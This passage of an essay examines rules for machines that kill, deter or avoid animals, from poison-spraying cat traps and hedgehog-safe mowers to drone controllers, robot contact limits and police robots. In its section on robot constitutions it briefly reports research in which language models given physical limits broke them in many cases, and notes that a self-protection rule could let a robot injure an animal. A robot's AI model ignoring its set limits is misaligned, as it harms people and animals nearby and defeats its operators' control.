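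Controlling cats is harder in open forest. Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that cat activity fell by up to 49% across four Western Australian sites. In the same trials, Wayne and colleagues found that the fall was significant at only one of the four sites when compared with an untreated site. They also found evidence that new cats can move in quickly. A larger trial of the AI version ran across 2025 and 2026. Page reports that cat activity fell again, but scientists are still analysing the data. All of these results are for cats, not for the numbats and bilbies that the killing is meant to save.

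### Other machines that kill

Self-resetting traps are a better compromise for small pests. In the Goodnature A24, a New Zealand design, a rat or stoat puts its head into a housing to reach a lure and touches a trigger, and a gas-driven piston strikes its skull. The trap then resets itself. It needs no camera because it selects animals mainly by the shape and height of its entrance. The animal's head is also in a known place, so the trap can kill by force within seconds or minutes. The Felixer has to use a slow poison because it works at a distance, which it does because cats are wary of unfamiliar objects. A piston trap can still kill any animal that fits the entrance and is attracted to the lure, and it takes no photograph to record the death.

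ASME's *7 Invasive Species Hunting Drones* describes two underwater robots, COTSbot and its cheaper successor RangerBot, which Queensland University of Technology developed to recognise crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and inject them with bile. The starfish die within 24 hours. Taking up to a day to die would be appalling for a cat, but it matters much less for a starfish, which has no brain and is less likely to be sentient than a crab or even an insect.

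Starfish also barely move. A robot that finds one could mark the spot and come back later or, if it had a connection, send a picture to a person and wait for an answer. Requiring human approval would therefore slow a reef robot somewhat but would not defeat its purpose.

Lionfish are a harder case because, as fish, they very probably feel pain. ASME describes a student-built submarine that identifies a lionfish, fires a spear into it and moves on, so nobody sees how long the fish takes to die. The students trained it on thousands of pictures of lionfish but only a few of scuba divers, whom it most needs to avoid. Another robot, the Guardian LF1, stuns lionfish with a low-voltage current and sucks them into a tube, so the people who collect them at least have a chance to check the catch and kill it quickly.

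### Who decides that a cat will die

A person has no time to approve a Felixer shot, because the device has less than a fifth of a second between recognising a cat and firing, and a moment later the cat has gone. Several people share the decisions beforehand. The regulator approves the dose and the label, the maker writes the targeting software, the land manager chooses the mode, and a ranger chooses where to place the device.

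New South Wales closely controls who uses the machine and where. Its order requires users to complete training, including the maker's own course, and to have the landholder's written consent. An authorised officer must assess the risk before handing over any cartridges. An individual who breaks the order faces a fine of up to A$60,000, and a company up to A$120,000. The order does not specify a targeting mode or a software version. During the desert trial, the parks service insisted on conservative mode for the first 24 months, while the maker upgraded the software 11 times. An upgrade can change which animals the machine shoots, so the permit should name the software version, and the machine should return to photo-only mode after any change to its targeting.

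Routine work by rangers also affects which animals die. Reardon-Smith watched one ranger scrape a patch of rainforest floor until it was level enough for the lasers. The ranger also began standing the device on artificial grass so that heavy rain would splash less mud onto the camera and sensors. In Victoria, heavy rain washed away the gravel under one unit and misaligned its beams. In the desert, faults kept each model out of action 15–18% of the time on average. It is too optimistic to base a rule on an unattended machine staying as accurate for months as it was in testing. The device should at least disable firing when it detects that it has tilted or that something is covering a sensor.

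### Catching the cat alive

A machine can also catch the animal and leave the killing to a person. The Humane Animal Net Device (HAND) is a soft net trap that identifies a cat with a thermal camera and image recognition, triggers the net, and sends an alert to a phone by satellite or 5G. Bush Heritage Australia's *AI-Powered Innovation Targets Feral Cats to Protect Threatened Native Wildlife* reports that the trap caught its first feral cat in June 2025, at a reserve in northern New South Wales. The charity and its partners are building more than 100 of the traps for nine trial sites.

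Unlike the Felixer, the net gives people time to look at the animal, scan it for a microchip, return a pet to its owner or let a bandicoot go. An animal targeted by mistake then spends some hours in a net instead of possibly dying. This could matter a lot on French Island in Victoria, one of the trial sites, where earlier traps without image recognition regularly caught bandicoots and echidnas.

Whether a net causes a cat less suffering than 1080 poison depends on how quickly someone reaches the net and how long the poison causes severe suffering, which is still disputed. With the illustrative weights from the fox example, four hours of moderate distress in a net comes to 12 points. Death by 1080 comes to 30 points if it involves three hours of severe suffering, but only about 3 if the severe part lasts 20 minutes. Bush Heritage Australia expects the alerts to save thousands of hours of driving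 to check traps, but gives no figures for injuries, wrong captures or the time that animals spend waiting.

The rules for such a trap should set a maximum time between the alert and a person's arrival, and the trap should switch itself off when nobody is on call, when it loses its connection or when the weather is dangerously hot. The rules should also require the person to identify the animal on the spot, since someone who sees only a photograph can't scan for a microchip. Where pets, devils or hares are common, these conditions are worth the extra work. In a remote fenced reserve with no animals that the Felixer misclassifies as cats, the main reason to use a net is to spare the cat a death by 1080.

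## Preventing injury to animals the machine is not meant to act on

Running over a hedgehog does not help a robotic mower cut the lawn. Because there is no benefit to weigh against the injury, a rule to avoid harm suits the mower better than a test of proportionate force. The same is true of harvesters, weeding robots and camera drones. Machines built to kill animals also hit the wrong ones, but the main remedy for that is better targeting.

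A mower that avoids hedgehogs needs a sensor, takes longer or leaves some grass uncut, and people can reasonably disagree about how much expense and inconvenience an owner should accept for such precautions.

### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

A frightened hedgehog tends to curl up instead of running away. Tran and colleagues cite an experiment by Rasmussen and colleagues, which found that many robotic mowers fail to detect hedgehogs and injure them badly, especially small and young ones. Oliver Bendel, a Swiss researcher who studies how to build moral rules into machines, suggests in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines* that mowers probably kill thousands of hedgehogs a year worldwide, though this figure is a guess.

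The simplest precaution is to run the mower only by day, because hedgehogs are active mainly at night. This needs no detector, and either the owner can set the schedule or the maker can set it at the factory. A night-time ban is also easy to enforce, because a neighbour can see whether a mower is running but can't tell by looking whether its detector works. The ban does not protect sick hedgehogs that are out by day, or frogs and slow worms on the lawn.

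Bendel's HAPPY HEDGEHOG prototype adds a two-stage detector. A thermal camera checks the mower's path for anything warm, and the mower pauses if it finds something. Image-recognition software, which four students trained on more than 300 pictures of hedgehogs, then examines the object. The mower stops for longer only if the software recognises a hedgehog, so a sun-warmed stone causes just a short pause.

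The prototype recognised hedgehogs easily in the laboratory. Bendel expects tall grass, dirty lenses and hedgehogs facing away from the camera to make this harder in a garden. The second stage, which identifies the species, may also be unnecessary. A poison sprayer has to identify the species, but a mower could steer around every warm object it can't safely drive over. This would protect hedgehogs whichever way they face, but not frogs, which are about as cool as the grass.

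Safety standards offer animals little protection. According to Tran and colleagues, EN ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, puts animals and passers-by in the same generic category as inanimate objects, "safety-related objects". The EU Machinery Regulation protects hedgehogs only indirectly.

A standard for mowers would need a test that anyone can repeat without hurting an animal. Cukor, Bartoška and colleagues (2019), in *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns*, solved a similar problem by hiding five-litre containers of lukewarm water in a field to stand in for fawns. A hedgehog dummy would have to match a real hedgehog in warmth, height and weight. It should also come in a juvenile size, since young hedgehogs suffer the worst injuries. Testers should place it in long grass as well as on a tidy lawn.

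### Fawns and nests at harvest time

Roe deer fawns respond to danger by lying flat and still, which hides them from foxes but does not protect them from mowers. In Central Europe most births fall in late May and early June, when farmers cut their meadows. Mowers can be 14 metres wide and travel at more than 15 kilometres an hour. One estimate put deaths in West Germany in the 1970s at 84,000 fawns a year. In *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, Cukor, Matějka Košinová and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from old figures to infer that machines now kill hundreds of thousands a year across Central Europe.

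The best-tested remedy is to search the field before mowing. In the Czech trial of 2016–2018, a drone with a thermal camera crossed each field early in the morning, when fawns stand out most from the cool grass. The pilot recorded each warm spot's position, and gamekeepers carried the fawns to safety, using tufts of grass to avoid touching them with bare skin. Mowing began straight afterwards, before the fawns could return. The team found 24 fawns in 13 flights over about 130 hectares. They walked the fields after mowing and found no dead fawns.

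The trial had no unsearched fields for comparison, and people can overlook a dead fawn, so the reported success rate of "up to 100%" is a best case. Time is the tighter limit, because the search took 1.76 minutes a hectare and worked for only about two hours after dawn. Even without stopping to change batteries, one drone could cover at most 68 hectares in a morning, which the largest mowers could cut in a little over three hours.

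A contractor who mows all day has to choose which fields to search. *Spatial scaling in bed-site selection by roe deer fawns*, which draws on more than 600 resting places, recommends starting with fields near patches of woodland in varied countryside, particularly when the surrounding fields are already mown. It also recommends searching most carefully in dense vegetation, where fawns are hardest to detect.

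Driving the deer away beforehand would make the search unnecessary, but success depends on the method. Cukor and colleagues tested a commercial scent repellent on 20 plots and left five untreated. The median number of adult deer rose from 5.7 to 8.3 per 10 hectares after treatment, close to the 7.9 on the untreated plots, and the differences were not statistically significant. The repellent had no detectable effect on fawn numbers either. Black plastic sacks on two-metre poles worked better in an earlier study by Jarnemo. Mothers moved 18 of the 22 fawns lying near the sacks on the day the sacks went up, and three more the next day.

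Engineers have also put the camera on the tractor. In *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras*, Steen, Villa-Henriksen and colleagues (2012) drove past a caged rabbit and a caged chicken at up to 15 kilometres an hour. The software detected the animals in nearly every video frame that showed them in ordinary grass. When the chicken was in dense grass, the software detected it in only four of 15 frames, all close to the camera, and people watching the video also struggled to see it. The team tested one rabbit and one chicken on one June day, so the results provide little evidence of how well the software works on hot afternoons, when sunlit grass can look as warm as an animal.

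*Detection of Bird Nests during Mechanical Weeding by Incremental Background Modeling* cites research in which weeding row crops destroyed 50–100% of skylark nests. Because nobody can move a ground-nesting bird's nest to the edge of the field, the machine has to locate the nest and go around it.

Santangeli, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating drone-borne thermal imaging with artificial intelligence to locate bird nests*, trained a neural network to find lapwing nests in thermal pictures from a drone. Nearly all the nests it reported were real (97.8% precision), but it found the nest in only 82.7% of the pictures that contained one. Missed nests matter more for a weeding machine, because it may destroy a nest it misses, while a false alarm only leaves a few weeds in place. A drone that photographs each nest several times would miss a smaller share of nests than of pictures, because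 it needs to detect each nest only once.

Flying the drone at 25 metres instead of 15 doubled the chance of missing a nest but covered the field in fewer passes. False alarms were more common in warm, clear weather and over ploughed soil, where sun-warmed stones can resemble nests.

### A decision tree for sparing ladybirds

A machine that detects something in front of it still needs a rule for how to respond. Bendel's *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* proposes writing such rules as decision trees. The designer starts with one task, such as vacuuming or braking, and lists the actions the machine can take. A series of yes-or-no questions then leads to one of those actions. Each question should be answerable from the machine's sensor data, and a designer can manage at most about 10 to 20 questions.

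The annotations give the reason for a question. A moral reason is required, and the designer can add others about cost or safe operation.

Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, applies the method to a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. The main branch runs like this:

1. Is there anything in the robot's path? If not, it keeps vacuuming.
2. Is it an animal? If not, the robot goes on to other checks.
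3. Is it small enough for the robot to suck up? A cat is not, so the robot doesn't need to shut down. A ladybird is, so it stops at once.

The third question is based on the moral assumption that people should not kill harmless small animals that can't get away in time. Someone who disagrees with the decision tree can point to the question or assumption they would change, which is much harder with a neural network that learned its behaviour from examples.

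The decision tree relies on the robot's sensors to determine whether an object is an animal. Bendel planned to check for the ladybird's colour, then its spots, and finally the whole insect, because a scrap of pizza can also be red with spots. The three students who built the prototype in 2017 had time to add only a colour sensor. The prototype recognised a simplified model of a ladybird by colour alone, stopped, and played a recording of a woman's cry.

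Bendel would let customers buy a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds but sucks up spiders, arguing that the owner's morality should decide in a home. This is harder to accept for a mower, because hedgehogs wander through many gardens and belong to none of the owners. If one household is indifferent to them, its mower could injure hedgehogs that the neighbours take care to protect.

### A fixed distance or a rising cost

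A drone filming wildlife rarely hits an animal, but it can frighten one, which the filming doesn't require. The obvious precaution is to keep the drone a minimum distance from animals. *CineWild* (Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a controller that penalizes disturbance.

The CineWild controller plans about two seconds ahead, flies the start of the plan and then plans again. It looks for the path and zoom setting with the lowest total penalty for composing the picture badly, coming close to the animal, entering the animal's view and accelerating hard. Zooming in lets the drone get a close-up without approaching.

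For a simulated giraffe, the controller forbids the drone to come within 5 metres and treats 20 metres as the distance at which noise starts to disturb the animal. If the adjustable weights are set to 1 for simplicity, the cost C at a distance of d metres is

C = (d − 20)² + 1, from 5 to 20 metres

C = e^(−0.5(d − 20)), beyond 20 metres

| Distance | Fixed minimum of 20 m | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|
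| 4 m | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 10 m | Forbidden | 101 |
| 15 m | Forbidden | 26 |
| 20 m | Allowed, no cost | 1 |
| 22 m | Allowed, no cost | 0.37 |
| 25 m | Allowed, no cost | 0.08 |

Under the fixed minimum, 20 metres is as acceptable as 25, so nothing keeps the drone farther away than required. In ten simulated runs, it spent 90.9% of its time within a metre of the boundary, compared with 9.7% for CineWild. Its average distance was 19.8 metres, compared with 23.5 metres for CineWild.

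That margin helps if the giraffe steps towards the drone or if someone has set the boundary too close, though a fixed minimum of 24 metres would have provided much of it. The graded cost has a clearer advantage when the drone is already too close. Each run began 13 to 15 metres from the giraffe, where the fixed rule forbade every available position and gave the controller no way to rank them. The drone did retreat, but its camera lost the shot as it did. A graded cost falls with every metre of retreat, so the controller can still rank positions. The firm 5-metre limit is still necessary, because without it a designer who valued a shot highly enough could set the weights so that the drone flew right up to the animal.

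A drone can obey a distance rule and still be in an animal's view. In a second simulation, the drone was asked to film a tiger from 10 metres. The fixed minimum was 8 metres, so the rule never took effect, and the drone spent 74.7% of the time in the tiger's view. CineWild cut this to 2.5%, but it used a separate ban on entering the animal's field of view at close range, so the result is not evidence for graded costs. The simulated tiger also saw only 37.5 degrees ahead of it, whereas a real tiger sees more than 180. When the simulated tiger suddenly turned its head towards the drone, CineWild took almost 11 seconds on average to move the drone out of sight.

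Pueyo and colleagues have not tried the controller on live animals. Their hardware trial used a lion puppet, and a human pilot carried out the flight commands. The distances are also illustrative, and real giraffes have reacted to drones up to 100 metres away. The drone's behaviour depended heavily on the chosen distance. Changing the weight on closeness from 5 to 45 altered the time spent too near the giraffe by less than two percentage points, while changing the 20-metre threshold moved the drone to the new threshold. Anyone who adopts such a controller should put much more effort into measuring the distance at which the species reacts than into tuning the weights.

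### When to stop and when to go round

Detecting an animal helps only if the machine can react in time. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is roughly

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is how hard it brakes. A tractor at 15 kilometres an hour with a half-second delay and gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres. The camera that Steen and colleagues tested looked at grass about 5 metres away, which leaves no margin. Their software also waited for three consecutive detections before it reported an animal, and at that speed the rabbit appeared in only five frames.

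Bendel's decision tree for a self-driving car checks for objects within 40 metres, though Bendel says a formula should replace that figure. With the same delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and 69 metres from 100. Even a car with good detection can detect an animal too late to avoid hitting it. Tran and colleagues describe a Waymo self-driving car that detected a small dog but still killed it. They also found videos of Teslas hitting deer that were standing still at night, apparently without detecting them.

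Stopping for every possible animal slows mowing. The Czech fields held about one fawn per 5.4 hectares, though they probably had more fawns than most, since every flight found at least one. At that density, a mower that cuts 21 hectares an hour would come across about four. If each stop takes five minutes while the driver carries the fawn away, every hour of mowing takes 20 minutes longer. One false alarm per hectare would add another 105 minutes. Cukor and colleagues suggest that such delays are why cameras on mowers never caught on.

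Going round is much cheaper. If a 14-metre-wide mower leaves a strip 10 metres long uncut at each false alarm, one false alarm per hectare means the farmer loses 1.4% of the grass and almost no time. Santangeli and colleagues propose a similar response for nests, where the tractor steers away or lifts its equipment. Lifting the blades is safe only if the wheels also miss the spot.

A harm-avoidance rule has to name the animals it covers, because nobody could comply with one that protected every insect. Bendel's decision tree for cars exempts insects and molluscs because a car that braked for them might not move at all in summer. Even without sensors, farmers can protect some of the animals a rule leaves out by cutting higher, leaving an uncut strip at the edge, or mowing from the centre outwards so that animals able to flee are not trapped in the last patch of grass.

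## How rules for animals differ from rules against harming people

Machines that work near people usually follow a stricter rule against causing harm than a mower designed to avoid hedgehogs does, and engineers set the rule's limits in measurable units. The law allows force against people in a few settings, mainly policing, where the rules are closer to those for animals.

### How hard a robot may press on a person

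A collaborative robot works beside people without a fence, so it sometimes touches them. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) limits the force and pressure of that contact. The limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the robot clamps the person against something or strikes them and moves on. For clamping, the pressure limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre on the temple and 260 on the palm of the dominant hand.

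Both figures come from tests on more than 100 volunteers at the University of Mainz. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's social accident insurer DGUV, calls the result a human pain threshold map. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a retest with the same kind of device. A supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a small metal probe against the volunteer, who wore a sleep mask and headphones and held a switch. When the pressure became slightly painful, the volunteer pressed the switch and the probe sprang back.

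The limit is the third quartile of the results, so three-quarters of them are at or below it. Most volunteers would therefore feel slight pain at the limit. But Behrens and Pliske report that pain begins well below the force that causes severe injury, so there is still a margin between the limit and severe injury.

A pressure limit alone would let a broad surface push very hard, so a force limit applies as well:

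F(A) = p × A, up to a maximum of F_max

The permitted force F(A), in newtons, is the pressure limit p multiplied by the contact area A in square centimetres, up to a maximum force. Behrens and Pliske put that maximum at 70 newtons for the temple. With a pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre, an edge that touches half a square centimetre may press with up to 55 newtons, and a large flat pad may press with up to 70.

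The retest involved only 11 people but gave much lower pressure limits, 60 for the temple and 70 for the palm. The same edge could then press with at most 30 newtons. Behrens and Pliske recommend the lower figures and point to a South Korean study with similar results.

ISO is still revising the limits. Inmotion's *Collaborative Robot Safety Standards* reports that the limits became part of the main standard for robot systems, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists another ISO project on the thresholds, which began in June 2025. The retest accepted only healthy adults of working age, so its results are a poor guide to the limits needed to protect a child on a lawn.

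Nobody could set limits for animals this way, because an animal can't agree to the test or push a switch when it first feels pain. Researchers would have to infer pain from a flinch, a cry or a faster heartbeat, so almost every limit would be an estimate. Even for people, the limit for the neck muscle is an estimate. Physicians ruled out testing that muscle because pressure on the nearby nerves could make a volunteer faint, so Behrens and Pliske multiplied the limit for the jaw muscle by 1.1.

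### Animals in robot constitutions

Contact limits don't stop a robot from doing something dangerous with a gentle touch, such as handing a toddler a cup of hot coffee. Some engineers therefore give robots controlled by language models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary sentences. The software puts the list before each instruction and prompts the model to check whether the instruction breaks a rule.

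The first version of Google DeepMind's robot rules, in *AutoRT* (2024), adapts Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Its top rule is "A robot may not injure a human being." A separate safety rule bars any task "involving humans, animals or living things". This keeps a household robot away from pets, but it would also prohibit a machine built to move geese from doing so.

The order of the rules also matters. *AutoRT* requires the robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the top rule, which covers only people. Without the ban on tasks involving animals, a robot guarding sheep could injure a wolf to avoid being damaged. A designer who borrows these rules for a farm needs to put a rule about animals above the self-protection rule.

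In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used software to write the rules. The software adds a hazard, such as a chainsaw on the dining table, to a real photograph of a home or office. A language model then generates safe and unsafe instructions for that scene, and rules that would prevent the unsafe ones. Other software merges thousands of these rules into a constitution.

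The resulting rules are inconsistent about animals. The chainsaw picture produced a rule to "never point a running chainsaw at any living being". One list of 63 rules requires the robot to prioritise the safety of "humans and other living beings", but a list of 32 rules forbids physical harm and distress only to humans. A list of 306 includes "I should not damage or destroy plants", which would prevent a robot from weeding.

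If a robot is told to spray poison on a feral cat, the 63-rule list appears to forbid it, but nothing in the 32-rule list clearly does. Neither list establishes whether protecting a child takes priority over protecting a rabid dog. Sermanet and colleagues intend their lists for research, not deployment, and expect people to review and edit them. Researchers still use such lists. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), for example, gives the planner of a one-armed robot 63 rules with much the same wording.

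Sermanet and colleagues also had software amend the rules by repeatedly finding a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and adding a qualification. Asimov's ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the software changed it to allow for minimising harm. Another rule originally required the robot to do whatever it thought it should. After ten rounds, it required the robot to seek the least harmful outcome for everyone affected, "including non-human life". Agreement with people's judgements rose from 53% to 70.9%.

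In both cases, the amended rule requires the robot to weigh harms. This is useful in surgery but risky in a machine that carries poison. A general instruction to minimise harm, including harm to animals, could let the machine accept an injury to a person if that saved enough birds.

Models also don't always follow the rules they are given. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave leading models physical limits, such as a maximum weight to lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest model as its safest so far at following such limits. The model can also detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close.

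Parada describes no such safeguard for animals, and Jindal and colleagues drew their injury questions from American emergency department records. A robot could do very well on these tests without being tested on how it acts around dogs.

### When force against people is lawful

Under the United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, adopted in 1990, police should use force only if non-violent means fail or have no prospect of working. The force must be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to the aim. Before firing, officers should identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless the delay would put someone in danger. They may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

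This is close to the test for proportionate force against animals, except that protecting property never justifies killing a thief, however much the thief is about to destroy. In the fox example, saving enough lambs could outweigh the fox's death.

Police have occasionally used robots to apply force. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot after negotiations broke down. San Francisco later approved letting police robots use force, then reversed the decision after a public backlash.

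*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, explains why an officer's permission to use force should not pass automatically to a machine. Rules that restrain the police should generally apply to robots too, since an arbitrary search does no less harm when a robot carries it out. Rules that give the police powers should not carry over automatically, because many exist to protect officers who are in danger and have to decide in seconds. For example, the police may have grounds to use force against someone who shoots at an officer, but hardly against someone who shoots at a robot.

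Isaacs and colleagues suggest asking whether a robot should do the job at all, whether it needs the freedom an officer has, and whether the harms that the existing restraints were meant to prevent still arise. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, goes further with a model rule that bars robots from using force on people.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes a similar rule for patrol robots at the American border. Force applied by a robot would never count as "reasonable", even if an agent fully controlled the robot. The robot would have to stay at least two feet from people and could not detain or threaten anyone. It could bring water to a stranded migrant, but would have to show that it was not a threat and drop the package without touching the person.

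The proposal is stricter than the New South Wales rules for cattle collars, which forbid the farmer to trigger a pulse but allow the algorithm to trigger one. Under the proposal, neither the agent nor the software could use the robot to apply force near people.

The argument about self-defence applies to animals as well. A hiker may shoot a charging bear because the hiker could die, but a drone isn't alive. If a bear charges the drone, or an eagle attacks it, the drone should retreat or take the damage. The owner's financial loss is, on its own, a weak reason to hurt an animal.

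According to the Federation of American Scientists, most companies that sell legged robots in the United States forbid customers from using them to harm or intimidate "humans or animals". Nobody enforces these terms. Read literally, they would forbid an American rancher from using a robot dog to frighten wolves, as researchers in Italy are trying to do.

### The rules compared

| Point | Robots working near people | Police force against people | Machines that act on animals |
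|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A limit that no benefit can override | Weighed, but only a threat to life can justify killing | A cost to weigh |
| Possible targets | Nobody | A person whose own conduct makes force necessary | Any animal of a permitted kind in a permitted place |
| Warning and surrender | Not applicable | A warning the person understands; force ends on surrender | At best a signal the animal has learned; force should end when it leaves |
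| Consent and complaint | Workers can object, complain and sue | No consent, but a right to complain | Neither |
| Unit | Each person | Each person | Often the herd or population |
| Measure of distress | What people report | What people report | Heart rate, hormones and behaviour |
| After an error | Injury claim, and often a shutdown | Investigation, sometimes prosecution | Often only an entry in a log |

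Police need a reason to use force on a particular person, whereas a poison sprayer can target any cat, whether or not it has ever eaten a bilby. Colorado's rule on repeated wolf attacks is unusual in requiring officials to show that the same wolf or wolves were responsible. The requirement is there because the sheep remain in danger if officials kill the wrong wolf, not because a wolf can be guilty and deserve punishment.

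A person understands "stop or I'll shoot" the first time, but a cow learns what a warning tone means only after feeling a few of the pulses that follow it. Surrender is even harder to apply to animals. Police should stop when a person lies down and keeps still, because that person is probably giving up. A fawn does the same thing to hide, and a machine that waits for it to leave will go on frightening it. Rule-writers should treat an animal's stillness as a reason for the machine to stop, even though the animal has not left.

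Harm to people is easier to discover than harm to animals because people complain. Someone whom a robot arm pinches will shout, tell a supervisor and perhaps call a lawyer, and these complaints help rule-writers correct the safety rules. A deer with a damaged ear does none of this, so the maker may hear nothing and conclude that the machine is safe. Somebody has to go out and check whether animals have been hurt.

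It is only partly true that human safety rules protect individuals while animal rules work with averages, because the contact limits for people are also statistics. The committee that chose the third quartile accepted that most people would feel some pain at the limit. It made that judgement once, in advance, for everybody, and the robot may not apply a different limit because a task is urgent or a worker seems tough. Machines that act on animals often have more freedom to choose which animal to act on and how long to continue.

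A much higher error rate is acceptable in a machine that targets animals than in one used on people. In the desert trial, 3.6% of the Felixer's shots hit something other than a cat or a fox, which was a good result for such a device. No regulator would license a machine for use on people if it hit bystanders at that rate.

### Should animals get the same rule as people?

One argument for applying the same rule to animals and people is that babies are protected even though they, like foxes, cannot understand a warning or obey a law. Nobody would let a machine give babies electric shocks to keep them off a lawn, and it is hard to see why a lack of understanding should weaken a fox's protection if it does not weaken a baby's.

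A parent can pick a baby up, but nobody is responsible for a wild fox, and often nobody can move it gently. Force is therefore necessary more often with foxes, though that doesn't make it hurt them less.

Rules against harming people permit force against someone who is about to kill, so a supporter of equal rules for animals can accept shooting a rabid dog to protect a child without accepting a weaker rule for animals in general. A rule against ever harming a dog would leave the child undefended against a disease that is almost always fatal once symptoms appear. The exception would not cover killing healthy foxes in case they catch rabies, which governments in much of western Europe eliminated among foxes by putting vaccine in baits.

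Extinction is the harder case for applying the same rules to animals and people. A cat that walks past a Felixer is not attacking anything at that moment. Police may not shoot someone just because similar people often kill, so under equal rules nobody could use a Felixer to kill the cat, even if the last wild bilbies would disappear otherwise. Fences and live traps can save some populations, but nobody can fence a whole desert, so anyone who holds to equal rules has to accept that some species will be lost.

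Compassionate conservationists would still spare the cat. Because the bilbies it eats are individuals too, sparing it makes sense only if killing an animal is much worse than letting one die, and few governments take that view of wildlife.

The comparison with people still supports limits short of a complete ban. Few people think a good enough purpose entitles the police to torture a suspect. Similarly, a rule can forbid a machine from chasing an animal until it collapses, or from repeatedly shocking one that cannot escape, whatever the crop is worth. People could still protect bilbies under such limits.

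### Is weighing enough?

The opposite view is that such limits are unnecessary. If a machine counts all the harm it does and acts only when the benefit is greater, a fixed limit can only make its choices worse. For example, the limit will sometimes forbid a slightly longer chase that would have spared the animal ten later ones.

This would be right if the machine had all the relevant information. Suppose a deer crosses six farms in one night, and each has a drone that chases it for two minutes. Each drone calculates the harm of two minutes of running by a rested animal, which is small. But the deer runs for 12 minutes in total and may be close to exhaustion by the last farm, even though each drone did its own calculation correctly and no single log contains anything alarming.

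A less obvious problem is that errors in the estimates can make a drone chase animals wrongly, even when the estimates are correct on average. Suppose chasing a deer does 10 points of harm and prevents 8 points of damage, so the drone should leave the deer alone. If the drone estimates the damage at 13 half the time and at 3 the other half, its average is correct, but it still chases the deer whenever the estimate is 13.

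| Over 1,000 visits by deer | Per chase | 500 chases |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit in the drone's log | 13 − 10 = +3 | +1,500 |
| True net benefit | 8 − 10 = −2 | −1,000 |

Every decision looks justified in the log, but the drone has done more harm than good each time because it acts only on the estimates that are too high. A designer can reduce this problem by requiring the benefit to exceed the harm by a wide margin. In this example, a margin of more than 3 points would have prevented every chase.

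Both cases show bad weighing, and a better machine would share data with nearby machines and allow for its own errors. Such machines may be built. Until then, a cap on the total number of chases works even when the estimates are wrong, because a machine can count chases far more reliably than it can judge how much a deer's fear matters. The best rule for animals is therefore to weigh harms within fixed limits, with caps that cover all the machines in an area when the same animals meet several of them.

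### Why the rule that protects people comes first

If a machine might hurt a person, the rule that protects people has to override the one for animals. A farmer can get permission to use force on geese, but nobody has authorised the farmer's drone to use force on walkers, so hurting a walker is not an option the drone should weigh. This reason holds even if human pain matters no more than the same pain in a dog. A machine that weighed an injured walker against fifty geese would also depend on values that almost nobody agrees on. Even a utilitarian has a practical reason to prefer the override, because one injury to a person could lead to a ban on machines that spare many animals.

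A rule that puts people first works if it limits the risk to people and lets the machine consider animals when the risk is below that limit. Suppose one drone route has a one in 20 million chance of hitting a person but crosses a nesting colony, while another has a one in 10 million chance and avoids the nests. If the limit is one in a million, the drone may take the second route. If the rule required removing every risk to people before considering animals, the drone could never take off, because any drone might fall on someone.

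The override should also only stop the machine from acting, never require it to act. Asimov's law forbids a robot to let a person come to harm "through inaction", which on a farm would oblige the machine to attack any dog that looked likely to bite. *AutoRT* leaves out the inaction clause for a different reason: its robots can do little to help anyway. People who want a machine to defend them against dangerous animals should authorise that separately, with its own conditions.

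The override is most likely to fail when the machine mistakes a person for an animal. A rule that begins "if the target is a person" has no effect once the software has labelled a camper in a sleeping bag as a wild boar. If a detector makes that mistake with one person in a thousand and 20 people pass each night, it will target about seven people a year.

So the machine should treat a warm object as a person until there is good evidence that it isn't one, and should have at least one check that doesn't rely on the classifier. The Felixer's upper beam is such a check, because an adult breaks it however the software classifies them, though a crawling baby might not. The desert trial was too small to establish how well such protection works. There were no firings in 273 passes by people, but the error rate could still be about 1%.

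A stronger safeguard is to choose force that would be safe for a person. If the loudspeaker can't damage human hearing at the closest point anyone can reach, and the laser stays within the limits for human eyes, a machine that mistakes a camper for an animal will do little more than startle them. The contact limits serve the same purpose for a ground robot that might bump into someone, with a lower setting where children play. Because no setting makes a bullet safe, a machine that shoots should work only where a barrier keeps people out or where somebody on the spot checks every target.

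A bear that a drone is chasing can run into a person the drone never goes near, so recognising a person and stopping is not always enough. The two feet of clearance in the border proposal would keep a robot from hitting anyone, but it wouldn't protect people from a fleeing bear. A hazing drone therefore has to look for people along the animal's likely escape route before it starts. If someone walks into that route, the drone should back away so that the bear has no reason to keep running.

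## Writing the rules into a machine and checking that they hold

Suppose a farmer wants a robot to guard 200 sheep on an unfenced mountain pasture in summer. The robot would resemble the robot dogs being tested on Italy's Cansiglio plateau, which, according to Zazoom, should protect cattle and donkeys as well as sheep. The figures in the rules below are invented, and anyone writing rules for a real robot would have to replace them with measurements of local wolves, sheep and ground.

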